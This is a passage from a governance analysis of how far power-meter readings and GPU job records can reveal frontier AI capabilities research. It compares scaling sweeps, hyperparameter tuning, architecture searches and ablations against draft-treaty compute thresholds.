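Moving the sensor farther from the chip makes the evidence coarser still. Kimpson, Baker and Graham simulated a single power meter for a whole data center and looked for the regular rhythm of a large training run. Their method detected at least 96% of undisguised runs from five minutes of readings, with a 1% false alarm rate. It needed at least two readings a second. At one reading a second, the detection rate fell to 33%, because that is too slow to follow a cycle lasting about a second. Rahman and Tajdari could use one reading a second because they had nine signals from each chip.

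The simulation tested detection of one dominant training run. Both the compliant and the noncompliant data centers had four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs in the background, which together were allocated a tenth of the peak power for AI work. Much capabilities research consists of small runs like these, which this meter is designed to ignore. The meter can also misclassify ordinary work as training. Kimpson and colleagues warn that a large batch of evaluations, or a group of servers that only process prompts, may have a rhythm similar to that of training.

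### What the readings record about fine-tuning

The LLM-PowerTrace dataset shows in more detail how GPU power draw changes during fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues recorded 1,788 fine-tuning runs and 405 serving runs on four types of NVIDIA GPU, measuring each GPU's power every tenth of a second. They also logged the settings and the times of events such as checkpoint saves, so a reader can match changes in power to their causes.

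A fine-tuning run first draws power at two fairly steady levels while the software loads. It then repeats the forward pass, backward pass and optimizer update, as other training does. The forward pass draws a short burst of power, and the backward pass draws a longer, more uneven one. When the program saves a checkpoint, most of the computing stops and power falls almost to the level of an idle GPU.

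An inspector could learn a fair amount from such a trace, perhaps including how long each step takes and how often the job saves its work. But step length won't reliably separate fine-tuning from pretraining. The simulation by Kimpson and colleagues gives fine-tuning a slower rhythm (0.3 to 0.7 cycles per second, against 0.5 to 1.5 for other training), but the ranges overlap. The amount of computing in a step also depends on batch size and text length, which engineers choose for many reasons.

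The purpose of a run is even harder to infer. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on a standard set of instructions to study electricity use. A company adapting a model for an insurer could use the same model, batch size and hardware, and so could a researcher running an ablation, an experiment that removes or changes one part of a training method to see how much it matters. If the settings match, there is little reason to expect the power traces to differ.

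### Where the labels stop helping

Even a classifier that perfectly separated training from inference would misclassify many jobs under a rule on capabilities research. The table shows the label it would probably give each kind of work.

| Work | Likely hardware label | Capabilities research? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining a lab's next leading model | Training | Yes |
| Ablation of a new pretraining method | Training | Yes |
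| Fine-tuning a model for one insurer | Training | No |
| Training a bank's fraud detector | Training | No |
| Answering customers' questions | Inference | No |
| Generating data to train a frontier model | Inference | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning rollouts for a frontier model | Inference | Yes |
| AI agents designing experiments for a frontier model | Inference | Yes |
| Simulating the weather | Neither | No |

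Rollouts are a model's attempts at tasks during reinforcement learning. The model has to produce them before it can learn from their scores, so generating rollouts is inference, even though its purpose is training. If a company runs rollouts and parameter updates on separate chips, readings from the rollout chips may look like those of a busy server. Generating synthetic data, as the K2-Horizon team did, creates the same difficulty.

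Research agents are even harder to recognize. Scher describes AI systems that think through research ideas and write the code for experiments. Running these systems is also inference. Scher and Thiergart expect chip activity to be largely "data agnostic", so a model would look very similar whether it was answering questions about sports or cybersecurity. As agents take over more research, more of the work an inspector cares about will be labeled "inference".

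Earlier proposals had a different purpose. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) suggested that cloud providers could classify customers' jobs by their stage in a model's life: design, training, enhancement (which includes fine-tuning) and deployment. This was meant to help governments find and check very large training runs, at a time when a US executive order required companies to report runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. A provider could start with customers who rented enough chips for frontier training and ignore the vast majority of jobs.

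The design stage, in which people try out model designs, algorithms and datasets, is the closest of these to research. But many design experiments are small training runs, so a filter for size would remove them. Heim and colleagues thought classification was probably feasible for large-scale pretraining and inference, but that checking a job's specific code or data was not yet possible without looking at them directly. They also warned that even a 5% error rate might be too high if a provider had to report its findings to a regulator.

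A year later, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) considered a wider range of rules and concluded that workload classification was "too coarse-grained" to fully meet any of their verification goals. They thought it could play a valuable supporting role, but that rules against specific types of development or deployment need more detailed methods. Rules on capabilities research are of this kind, which fits Scher's doubts about chip classifiers.

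A rule based on training compute would make better use of the readings. Suppose the eight chips in rlind's invented example are H100s running at 40% of their peak speed. The job in the earlier record would then use about 7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and all twelve tasks in the sweep would use about 8.5 × 10²⁰ if they ran equally long. Even the larger figure is less than a tenth of the 10²² FLOP at which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would start to require approval for a training run. An inspector could be fairly confident that the sweep was below the threshold without knowing whether it was research.

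The readings can also help check a company's own labels. If a job that the company logged as customer serving shows regular optimizer updates, a reviewer has good reason to ask about it. The check wouldn't catch a company that logged an ablation as fine-tuning for a customer, or data generation as serving. For rlind's sweep, it could at most confirm that the script trains a model, which the edited learning rate already suggests.

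## Scaling sweeps and the hyperparameter searches that resemble them

A batch of jobs can reveal more than any single job in it. In a scaling sweep, a team trains many small models, varying their size and the amount of training data, to predict how a much larger model will perform. Labs want these predictions because they can usually afford to train their largest model only once. But engineers launch batches of similar jobs for many routine reasons, and some product teams run scaling sweeps too.

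### From small models to a large one

The compute needed to train a language model is roughly C = 6ND, where C is compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 covers the forward and backward passes. With a fixed compute budget, a team can train a larger model on fewer tokens or a smaller one on more. Teams run scaling sweeps to find which choice gives the lowest loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token.

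*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) set a pattern that many teams still follow. The team trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. One of their three methods, the equal-compute or "IsoFLOP" design, used nine compute budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. At each budget they trained models of several sizes and set the number of tokens so that every model used the same compute. The smallest models had too few parameters and the largest saw too little data, so the best size was in between, and the team found it by fitting a parabola to the losses.

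They then fitted a power law to the best sizes. The best number of parameters grew as compute to the power 0.49, and the best number of tokens as compute to the power 0.51, so a team with four times the compute should roughly double both. Finally, they extended the curve to 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly 200 times the largest budget in the series and the amount used to train Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters. The curve suggested that a model a quarter of Gopher's size, trained on four times as much data, would do better. They trained one with 70 billion parameters, called Chinchilla, and it outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tests.

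Recent sweeps follow the same plan with more automation. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, trained 255 models at budgets from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOP, 85 on each of three text datasets. They couldn't tune every model separately, so they used formulas to choose the settings. A model's width determined its number of layers, the number of tokens determined the batch size (the amount of data processed per step), and width and batch size together determined the learning rate. These settings therefore changed together across the sweep, whereas an engineer tuning a single model would usually vary them independently.

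The model card for Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens* describes a 2026 sweep by an open lab that publishes its experiments as it runs them. Its compute budgets ranged from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP. Before training the largest model, which had 25 billion parameters and 600 billion tokens, the team registered a forecast of its final loss. The forecast was within 0.2% of the result and took 1/300 of the compute used for the run.

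The model on this card has 6.7 billion parameters but trained on only 7 billion tokens, about one token per parameter. The usual rule of thumb after Chinchilla is 20. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers often go far above 20 because a small model trained for longer costs less to run. They have little reason to go as low as one for a product. Models with such low ratios are useful in a sweep because the fit could hardly separate the effect of size from the effect of data if every model had the same ratio. A batch that includes them is therefore probably a scaling sweep.

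Total compute is a poor clue. *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (2025) estimates only about 3,000 GPU-hours for a project with more than 450 runs. *Predictable Scale* (2025) reports nearly a million GPU-hours for 3,700 model configurations, in a search for formulas that give the best learning rate and batch size.

### Twelve jobs of each kind

The invented sweep below has twelve jobs, like rlind's. The GPU-hours are calculated assuming H100s running at 40% of peak speed, as in the earlier estimate for rlind's job.

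| Compute per job (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | GPU-hours per job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10¹⁸ | 100M, 200M, 400M | 10B, 5B, 2.5B | 4 |
| 2.4 × 10¹⁹ | 200M, 400M, 800M | 20B, 10B, 5B | 17 |
| 9.6 × 10¹⁹ | 400M, 800M, 1.6B | 40B, 20B, 10B | 67 |
| 3.84 × 10²⁰ | 800M, 1.6B, 3.2B | 80B, 40B, 20B | 270 |

In the first row, 6 × 100 million × 10 billion is 6 × 10¹⁸. Doubling the parameters and halving the tokens leaves the total unchanged.

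The scheduler's records would show four groups of three jobs. GPU-hours would be similar within each group and about four times as high in each successive group. Real groups would be less tidy, partly because small models often use a chip less efficiently. Memory use would vary within a group. At 16 bytes per parameter, as in the common training setup described earlier, the three smallest jobs need 1.6, 3.2 and 6.4 gigabytes before counting the data in progress. But if the team chose a batch size for each model that filled the chip, the memory readings would barely differ.

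The whole sweep takes about 1,075 GPU-hours, three quarters of it in the last row. The largest job uses less than a twentieth of the draft treaty's 10²² FLOP threshold for approval. Every run in Chinchilla's equal-compute series was also below the threshold, so the threshold alone would not have caught those experiments.

Now suppose an engineer uses LoRA to adapt an 8-billion-parameter model for an insurer. The engineer tries three learning rates, two adapter ranks (which set the size of the trainable add-on) and two random seeds (which set its starting values and the order of the data). That also makes twelve jobs. Each takes about one GPU-hour if it trains on 50 million tokens. In the records, the jobs would form a single group with nearly equal run times and memory use, and each would start by loading the same model.

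Hyperparameter tuning is a search for the best settings for a training job. Tuning software often starts many trials and stops the weak ones early, as *Deep Learning Workload Scheduling in GPU Datacenters* (2022) describes. This leaves many short jobs and a few long ones. Stopping runs early would spoil a scaling sweep like Chinchilla's, because Hoffmann and colleagues lowered each model's learning rate on a schedule matched to the planned length of its run, and a loss measured partway through would have been misleadingly high. A batch with many jobs stopped early is therefore more likely to be tuning than a scaling sweep.

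Some scaling sweeps don't leave neat groups, though. In another of their methods, Hoffmann and colleagues trained models of each size for four different lengths, without matching the compute. *A Large Scale Investigation of Scaling Limits in Chemical Language Models* (2025) describes a design that uses less compute, with one long run for each model size and short runs that branch off it to measure the loss at each budget. If each branch were a separate job, the scheduler would list one long job and several short ones that load an existing checkpoint, which looks a lot like fine-tuning.

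Conversely, a search that varies only the learning rate can be part of frontier work. *Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026) describes how a team chose the learning rate for a model with 155 billion parameters. The model uses 17 billion of them for each token, so the main run of 10 trillion tokens took about 10²⁴ FLOP, around the level above which the draft treaty would ban training. Testing five learning rates for the full 10 trillion tokens, even on a model a tenth of the size, would have taken about half as much compute as the main run. So the team tested learning rates in short runs and extrapolated. The job records for those runs could look much like rlind's.

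Some projects combine the two kinds of sweep. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) tested grids of learning rates and batch sizes on models with 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, extending a grid and running more jobs if the best setting was at its edge. It then used the results to choose settings for models with 4 and 10 billion parameters. The jobs for one model size would look like ordinary tuning if seen alone.

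A descriptive job name would save an inspector much of this work. Marin publishes models with names such as "isoflop-1ep18-d512-L6-B32-dclm-default", which gives the design, the budget (10¹⁸ FLOP), the width, the number of layers, the batch size and the dataset. Other teams don't have to use descriptive names, and a name like "run_b" gives none of this information.

### How common repetitive jobs are

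The best available count comes from the Vector Institute, a Canadian nonprofit for AI research. In *Horizontally Fused Training Array*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021) studied two months of records from its cluster from summer 2020, covering 51,338 jobs and 471,768 GPU-hours. To find small jobs that could share a GPU, they wrote a rule for tagging repetitive ones. Each job had to request a single GPU without specifying a machine. The same user had to submit the batch within 60 seconds, and the job names had to score at least 0.9 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical.

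| Type of job | Share of GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, single GPU | 46.2% |
| Isolated, single GPU | 3.5% |
| Distributed across GPUs | 24.0% |
| Other or unidentified | 26.3% |

The team could not see the jobs' code, for security and intellectual property reasons, so they checked the tags by reading job names and interviewing 11 of the cluster's most active users. The differences between job names were usually small, such as a different learning rate or optimizer. Seven of the users said that more than half of their jobs were repetitive single-GPU training, and four of those seven put the share above 95%.

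So nearly half of the cluster's computing went to batches of near-identical jobs, and repetition by itself is very weak evidence of frontier research. The tag covers tuning, searches over model design and repeated runs that check whether a result depends on the random seed. It would also cover a scaling sweep of small models on single GPUs if the names were similar enough, so the 46.2% is not a false positive rate for scaling sweeps. Marin's names might not be similar enough, because two of its names for models in the same sweep differ in 6 of 38 characters without their random suffixes, a similarity of about 0.84. The rule would also miss rlind's batch, because each task uses eight GPUs.

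The Vector Institute's cluster served 501 academic researchers before the boom in large language models, and three of its four groups of GPUs contributed records for only the last 11 days. An AI company's records in 2026 could look quite different. Product engineers may repeat jobs less often than academics preparing papers, or more often if agents launch their jobs.

Other counts are less reliable. *Optimal Resource Efficiency with Fairness in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* (2024) reports that about 90% of jobs in Alibaba's clusters are recurring hyperparameter searches, but it takes this figure from an earlier paper. *Themis* (2019) reports hyperparameter searches in about 90% of projects at a large internet company, with a median of 75 jobs each. That sample contained only 85 projects, all submitted through a tuning tool, so the high share is unsurprising.

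The newest measurements are of GPU use. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026) reports that on one cluster, more than 70% of jobs used less than a fifth of the GPU's memory, and half kept its processing units less than 5% busy on average. Wang, Yang and colleagues found similarly low use when they sampled 13 repetitive jobs, the busiest reaching 24%. But low use doesn't show that a job belongs to a batch, since an engineer may have left a session open.

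### Advertising teams that run scaling sweeps

Some scaling sweeps are ordinary engineering. Recommendation models, which choose the posts or advertisements a person sees, tend to improve predictably with size and compute, as language models do, and small improvements are worth a lot of money. *Generative Recommendation for Large-Scale Advertising* (2026) reports live tests of four models, in which the revenue gain rose from 2.13% with the smallest (30 million parameters) to 4.43% with the largest (320 million). *LLaTTE* (2026) models the relationship between compute and prediction quality in advertising as a power law.

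*Data-Efficient Scaling-Law Discovery for Recommendation Systems via Coupled Hyperparameter Scaling* (Landy, Tiao and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account. It describes a system built at Meta that works out how each of the company's advertising models improves with size. The system varies the number of layers that combine information about users and ads, the width of those layers, and the size of the embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent each user, ad or other item). In the main studies, it first estimates how much compute each candidate design would need to answer a request, without training the model. It then trains 16 designs, fits curves to the results and uses the curves to choose four more.

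Meta applied this method to 34 production models over two development cycles. At 20 runs per model, that would be 680 full training runs. The models' prediction error fell by an average of 0.66%, and the company's main business measures rose by a total of 0.36%, which the team values at hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Engineers had previously sized the models by hand, and each decision took days to weeks of training.

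A job record for one of these searches would show 16 jobs with different widths and depths, followed by four more. An inspector could correctly identify it as a scaling sweep and then wrongly conclude that it was frontier capabilities research. One difference is that the jobs need not form groups with equal training compute, because Landy and colleagues compare models by the compute needed to serve them, but many language model sweeps don't form such groups either.

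In *Predictable Scaling*, a second Meta team (Wesanekar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shrinks a recommendation model by cutting its training data, layers, input features or embeddings. The team trains the smaller model with and without a proposed change, then predicts how much the change would help at full size. This saved 79 to 88% of the compute for the two models they studied. For one of them, the small versions correctly ranked all six changes whose effects were large enough to stand out from random variation between runs.

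One of the full-size models trains on 122 billion examples using 1,024 H100s, and a forward pass takes about 118 billion FLOP. If that figure is for one example and the backward pass takes twice as much, a full run uses about 4 × 10²² FLOP, enough to need approval under the draft treaty. The largest run in Chinchilla's equal-compute series used less than a tenth of that. Ranking runs by compute would therefore make a model that chooses posts and ads look more suspicious than the experiments that changed how labs train language models.

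The owner field may not help either, since Meta also develops large language models. Wesanekar and colleagues suggest that their method could extend to language models by using fewer tokens instead of fewer user interactions. The same internal tool could then launch both kinds of sweep.

### Fields that separate the cases

Four more fields would help an inspector: the range of model sizes, whether training starts from scratch, the type of data, and what the team runs next. The table applies them to four of the cases above and to *MiniLingua* (2025), a project to build a small open model for European languages. The team trained models with about 30, 60 and 110 million parameters to estimate the final model's loss, and tested learning rate and batch size separately.

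| Sweep | Model sizes | From scratch? | Data | What comes next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | Many | Yes | Text | 70B-parameter training run |
| Learning rates for the 155B model | May not vary | Yes | Text | 155B-parameter training run |
| Meta's advertising models | Many | Probably | User interactions | Live test, then serving |
| MiniLingua | Three | Yes | Text | Small-model training run |
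| Insurer's model (invented) | One | No | Insurance claims | Serving |

The range of model sizes is fairly easy to check. It appears in the job's configuration, and the size of a saved checkpoint gives a good estimate of the number of parameters, whatever the user called the job. The range separates most scaling sweeps from the insurer's tuning, but not from Meta's advertising work. Systems engineers also vary model size. *LM-SimBench* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) profiled 348 configurations across 23 model settings to see how different ways of splitting training across chips affect speed and memory. Its outputs are timings and memory readings, from which an inspector could tell that the work was not meant to find out how good a larger model would be.

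The training loss, if recorded, also shows whether a job starts from scratch. A new language model assigns nearly equal probability to every possible token, so its first loss should be around the natural logarithm of its vocabulary size. For Marin's sweep, with a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, that is 11.8. A model being fine-tuned on ordinary text starts far lower. An inspector using this test would clear the insurer's sweep, but would also clear the branching design used for the chemical models unless they traced its checkpoints back to the long runs that produced them.

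The best way to recognize the advertising models is by their type of data, because click logs look nothing like web text. The type of data also helps identify scientific models. The chemical study used equal-compute budgets from 3 × 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and *Neural Scaling Laws for Jet Generation* (2026) applies the same design to sprays of particles studied in physics. In job records without a data field, either study could be mistaken for language model research. By contrast, *Continuous Diffusion Scales Competitively with Discrete Diffusion for Language* (2026) uses budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOP to compare new kinds of language model with the standard one, which is closer to what a research rule would target.

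Data fields can be missing even when nobody is hiding anything. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), which tests whether language models can forecast training runs, includes a record of a Marin run with no link to its data mixture or tokenizer. The ledger that Dean and Larsen propose would require an entry naming the dataset for every research job. Even then, knowing that a job used text data wouldn't distinguish MiniLingua from a frontier lab.

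The team's next step can make that distinction. If a large pretraining run uses the learning rate or model shape that a sweep predicted, the sweep was almost certainly preparation for it. If the next step is a live test on advertisements, the sweep was product work. This is the strongest of the four fields, but the evidence arrives late, perhaps months after the sweep. Sometimes there is no larger run at all. Held and colleagues used their 255 models to study how scale affects gaps between academic subjects, English dialects and risky behaviours. This was a textbook scaling sweep, but it is hard to call it capabilities research. A paper may also provide formulas for others to use, as *Predictable Scale* does, so the large run that uses them may appear only in another company's records.

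## Architecture search and small algorithm experiments

A scaling sweep helps a team decide how large a model to train. The team also has to choose an architecture (the number and width of the model's layers and the operations inside them) and a training algorithm. A rule on capabilities research would be meant to cover experiments that improve either. Some teams use an architecture search, in which a program proposes and tests many designs. Others run ablations, which test one change at a time against a working model.

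### Letting a program propose the designs

Google sells architecture search as a cloud service, and Google Cloud's *About Agent Platform Vertex AI Neural Architecture Search* explains the steps. The customer defines a set of up to 10²⁰ possible designs. A program called the controller picks some of them, and the service trains each one briefly, typically for an hour or two on two GPUs. Each trial returns a score that can combine accuracy with memory use and latency (the delay before the model answers). The controller uses the scores to pick the next designs. After about 2,000 trials the scores level off, and the customer trains the best ten designs in full. In Google's example of an average project, the search takes 6,000 GPU-hours, the full training takes 1,920, and the total bill is about $12,700.

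A scheduler would record an architecture search as a long series of short jobs, perhaps ten at a time, followed by a few much longer ones. Parameter counts and memory use would vary from job to job, but not in the regular steps of a scaling sweep. Google's architecture search service also has its own type of job record. Documentation from Chef, a maker of server management software, lists the record's fields, which include the search space, the number of parallel trials and the number of failed trials to allow. Jobs from a team that writes its own controller don't carry this label.

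In newer searches, language models write each design as code, so they aren't limited to a preset list of options. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ASI-ARCH, a system that looked for better forms of linear attention, which needs less computation than the attention operation in standard language models. AI agents proposed a design, wrote the code, trained a model with 20 million parameters on a billion tokens, and used the result to propose another design. The system compared every design with the same baseline, an existing architecture named DeltaNet. A monitor stopped runs that trained at less than half the baseline's speed or had a suspiciously low loss. If a run crashed, another agent fixed the code and resubmitted it.

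The system ran 1,773 of these small experiments. About 150 designs advanced to tests at 340 million parameters, and five to tests at 1.3 billion. The best one scored 0.97 points higher than DeltaNet on average across 14 benchmarks, while Mamba2, the strongest human design in the comparison, scored 0.34 points higher than DeltaNet.

The project took about 20,000 GPU-hours, half of them on the smallest models. By the 6ND formula, each small experiment needed about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, which an H100 at 40% of peak speed could do in five minutes. The small experiments actually averaged more than five GPU-hours each. Evaluation and unoptimized code probably explain much of the gap. An inspector who estimated FLOP from GPU-hours, as with rlind's job, would get a figure many times too high.

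Searches of this kind also tend to leave many unfinished jobs. In *AutoResearch-RL* (2026), an agent ran 101 experiments on a small language model in about 8 GPU-hours and stopped 54% of its experiments early. A batch with many cancelled jobs could therefore be either an architecture search or ordinary tuning.

### Changing one component

*The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes how a Hugging Face team built SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter language model for phones and other small devices. The team's usual ablation trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 45 billion tokens, which took a day and a half on eight H100s. The team changed only one thing, such as the attention mechanism, and compared the loss and benchmark scores with the baseline's. If a change altered the number of parameters much, the team could adjust the width or number of layers to compensate. Models of equal size trained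 on equal amounts of data use roughly equal compute, so a better score can't come merely from a bigger model. Changes that helped became part of the next baseline.

The invented records below show three jobs of each kind. Slurm does not normally record what is in the changes and parameters columns, but an inspector with a ledger like Dean and Larsen's could work it out from the code.

| Job | Change | Parameters | GPU-hours | State |
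|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search 412 | New layer code | 22M | 5.1 | Completed |
| Search 413 | New layer code | 19M | 0.4 | Cancelled |
| Search 414 | New layer code, two more layers | 26M | 6.3 | Completed |
| Ablation 1 | None (baseline) | 1.24B | 296 | Completed |
| Ablation 2 | Attention | 1.23B | 291 | Completed |
| Ablation 3 | Normalization | 1.24B | 298 | Completed |

Without those two columns, the ablations look like ordinary tuning, with nearly equal run times. The configuration file can help distinguish them from tuning. Hugging Face's file has separate sections for the model, optimizer and data, so an inspector could compare two files to see which kind of choice the team was testing. The recurring baseline is a weaker clue, because anyone tuning a product also needs a baseline.

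Ablations can use a lot of compute. The SmolLM3 team ran more than 100, which took 115,200 GPU-hours, compared with 276,480 for the main training run. An inspector who counted only the main run would therefore miss a large part of the project.

### The compute behind 36 innovations

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much computing it took to develop the ideas used in two leading open models, Llama 3 from Meta and DeepSeek-V3 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, listed 36 pretraining innovations that the developers had used. The list includes the Transformer, the architecture behind most language models, along with later changes to its parts, methods for preparing data, and ways to split training across many chips.

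For each innovation, Barnett added up the FLOP used to train every model in the original paper. Barnett also estimated hardware capacity, the combined speed of the chips in TFLOP/s (trillions of operations per second). The Transformer experiments ran on one machine with eight GPUs and used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, including ablations, which is less than a single task uses in rlind's invented sweep.

Nine of the 36 innovations needed negligible FLOP. Most of these were faster ways to do mathematically identical calculations, so a few training steps were enough to test them. They could still need a lot of hardware, in one case the equivalent of nearly 500 H100s. Among the other 27, FLOP grew about 2.5-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4), and hardware capacity grew about 2.1-fold. Barnett summarizes this as a yearly doubling for innovations that use significant resources. Computing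 per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold a year, so cheaper chips don't fully explain the growth.

Barnett then counted how many innovations would have been possible under each of two compute caps. About half would have been possible under a cap of eight H100s, and about half under a cap equal to the total FLOP OpenAI used to train GPT-2, its 2019 language model. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

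The hardware result is based on incomplete data. Thirteen innovations have no hardware estimate, including several that used the most FLOP. Fourteen of the other 23 used at most 8,000 TFLOP/s, roughly the capacity of eight H100s. The FLOP estimates also leave out failed experiments that never reached a paper, follow-up tests at larger scale, and unpublished work at closed labs. They therefore understate the compute researchers used, although researchers under a cap might have found ways to test the same ideas with less.

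Even with those gaps, the estimates show that job size cannot identify this kind of research. For 24 of the 36 innovations, all the published experiments together used less than 10²² FLOP, the draft treaty's approval threshold for a single run. A filter based only on job size would flag Meta's model for choosing posts and ads but miss the Transformer.

Recent innovations used more compute than earlier ones. Seven of the eight from 2024 used more than 6 × 10²² FLOP in total. If the trends continued to 2028, the median innovation with non-negligible compute would use about 10²⁴ FLOP. Projects of that size would be easier to notice, but their compute could still be split across many small jobs.

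### Ideas that need larger tests

Some of the most valuable ideas do not look impressive in a small experiment. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports ablations on small Transformers that measured how much each component reduced the compute needed to reach a given loss. Most reduced it by less than a factor of two. The paper also compares the Transformer with the LSTM, the older design that it largely replaced in language modelling. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

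Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at 2023 compute budgets, switching from an LSTM to an early Transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352. Chinchilla's rebalancing of model size and data also mattered more at larger scale. On a logarithmic scale, the two changes together account for 88% of the efficiency gains the team could reconstruct. These figures depend on a long extrapolation, since the largest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters. Better settings for the LSTM might also have narrowed the gap.

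Gundlach and colleagues point out that such innovations are hard to identify early, and that some algorithms might perform worse in small models but better in large ones. Hugging Face, by contrast, advises that a team can confidently rule out a change if it hurts at small scale. Following that advice saves compute but could discard algorithms of this kind. The reverse problem is more familiar, and Scher cites industry researchers who say that many ideas work well in small experiments and then scale poorly.

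A lab that is serious about an idea has to test it on larger models, and those tests appear in its records. In ASI-ARCH's records, the same layer code would appear at 20 million parameters, then at 340 million, then at 1.3 billion. Kahn (2026), in *The Karpathy Loop*, reports that Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI, let a coding agent run 700 experiments on a small language model over two days. The agent found 20 improvements, which cut training time by 11% when Karpathy applied them to a somewhat larger model. He expects every frontier lab to do this with many agents and to "promote the most promising ideas to increasingly larger scales."

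Scher concludes that a cluster of around eight H100s is effectively undetectable, but that researchers become easier to find when they validate their ideas at scale. If a declared company hands over its records, an inspector can trace a code change from one job to the next, though the trail may still be short. ASI-ARCH's largest runs used about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP each, roughly an eightieth of the draft treaty's approval threshold. The smaller changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested seemed to help about equally at every scale they tried, so a lab might adopt one without many larger tests.

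### Phones, video feeds and other products

Product teams also test many designs and keep a few. *MobileLLM-Flash* (Huang, Fedorov and colleagues, 2026) describes a search at Meta for language models that could start answering within about four seconds on a phone. The team took about 800 latency measurements on a Samsung Galaxy S25 and used them to predict the speed of other designs. It then tested 200 candidates that differed in number of layers, layer width and type of attention.

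The team made these candidates by pruning a model with 1.8 billion parameters, which means removing the parts that contributed least, and then trained each one on 2.6 billion tokens. It chose three for full training, which used 500 billion tokens for distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one's outputs, and another 800 billion to teach the models to follow instructions. Training the largest of the three, which has 1.4 billion parameters, took about 1.1 × 10²² FLOP by the 6ND formula. This phone model would be just above the draft treaty's approval threshold, while all of ASI-ARCH's runs would be far below it.

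Architecture searches for image models that run on phones date back to at least 2018, when a Google team sampled about 8,000 models for *MnasNet*, trained each for only five passes through the data, and measured their speed on Pixel phones. The table compares these searches with ASI-ARCH and Google's commercial service.

| Search | Short trials | Next stage | What increases |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASI-ARCH | 1,773 | About 150, then 5 | Model size, then data too |
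| MobileLLM-Flash | 200 | 3 | Training data |
| MnasNet | About 8,000 | 15 | Length of training |
| Google's service | About 2,000 | 10 | Length of training |

A narrowing series of trials is therefore weak evidence of frontier research. The last column is more useful. MobileLLM-Flash's finalists keep the same number of parameters and train for longer, because the phone limits their size. A researcher testing whether an idea scales has to make the model bigger. But a product team may also test a small model before building a larger one, so growth in model size isn't conclusive.

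Some of the work that most closely resembles research is done on recommendation systems. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026) describes AI agents at Google that rewrite the model that ranks videos on YouTube's watch page. The agents propose changes to the model's architecture, optimizer and training objective, train the new versions, and send the best to live tests with users. They run on the order of 100 experiments a week, while engineers working by hand ran between one and ten. At the agents' rate, a single product team would take about four months to run as many experiments as ASI-ARCH ran in its first stage.

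After exploring hundreds of options, the YouTube agents found a design in which one part of a layer controls how much of another part's output passes through. Wang, Wu and colleagues compare it to a gated linear unit. SwiGLU, one of the 36 innovations on Barnett's list, is in the same family. An inspector who saw an agent add a gate to a neural network and improve the loss over a baseline might still not know whether the network was for ranking videos or for a frontier language model.

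Other companies report similar systems. *AgentX* (2026) describes agents at Kuaishou, a Chinese video app, that in three weeks turned 374 ideas into 10 changes ready for launch. Those ideas covered recommendation strategy generally, but the system also runs ablations and combines architectures from different papers. *NOVA* (2026) describes agents that propose several changes to a recommendation model's architecture in each round and use test and training results to guide the next round.

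Search has also become cheap enough for very small projects. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026), a whole search for a task such as reading heart signals cost between $14 and $102. *Agentic Discovery with Active Hypothesis Exploration for Visual Recognition* (2026) used one GPU and a 30-minute limit per design to find classifiers for small photographs and medical images. Agents in *Agentic Autoresearch for Cell-Edge Power Control* (2026) ran 81 experiments in 26 hours to design a controller for wireless networks. Kahn reports that Karpathy's system ran 37 experiments overnight when the head of Shopify tried it on an internal model.

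None of these cases shows how common such searches are, and the Vector Institute's count doesn't separate them from other repetitive jobs. But an inspector who treated every automated architecture search as frontier research would flag a lot of ordinary engineering.

### Target hardware, latency and size

The most useful extra field is probably the device that the model has to run on. If a team exports every candidate to a phone and times it there, the model is almost certainly for a phone. The records might show a conversion to 8-bit numbers, a file sent to a test device and a latency measurement returned before the next trial. *Device-First Feedback* (2026) follows this procedure in every cycle. Its search is unusual, though, because a language model writes the designs and is then trained on the successful ones. An inspector could correctly conclude from the phone measurements that the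 product is a phone model, but miss that the project is also training an AI to design other AIs.

Latency is weaker evidence when the target is a server. A frontier lab also wants its models to answer quickly and use less memory. Grouped-query attention, another innovation on Barnett's list, reduces the memory a model needs while it generates text. A search that rewards low latency on data center GPUs could be for a customer service bot or for a frontier lab's next leading model.

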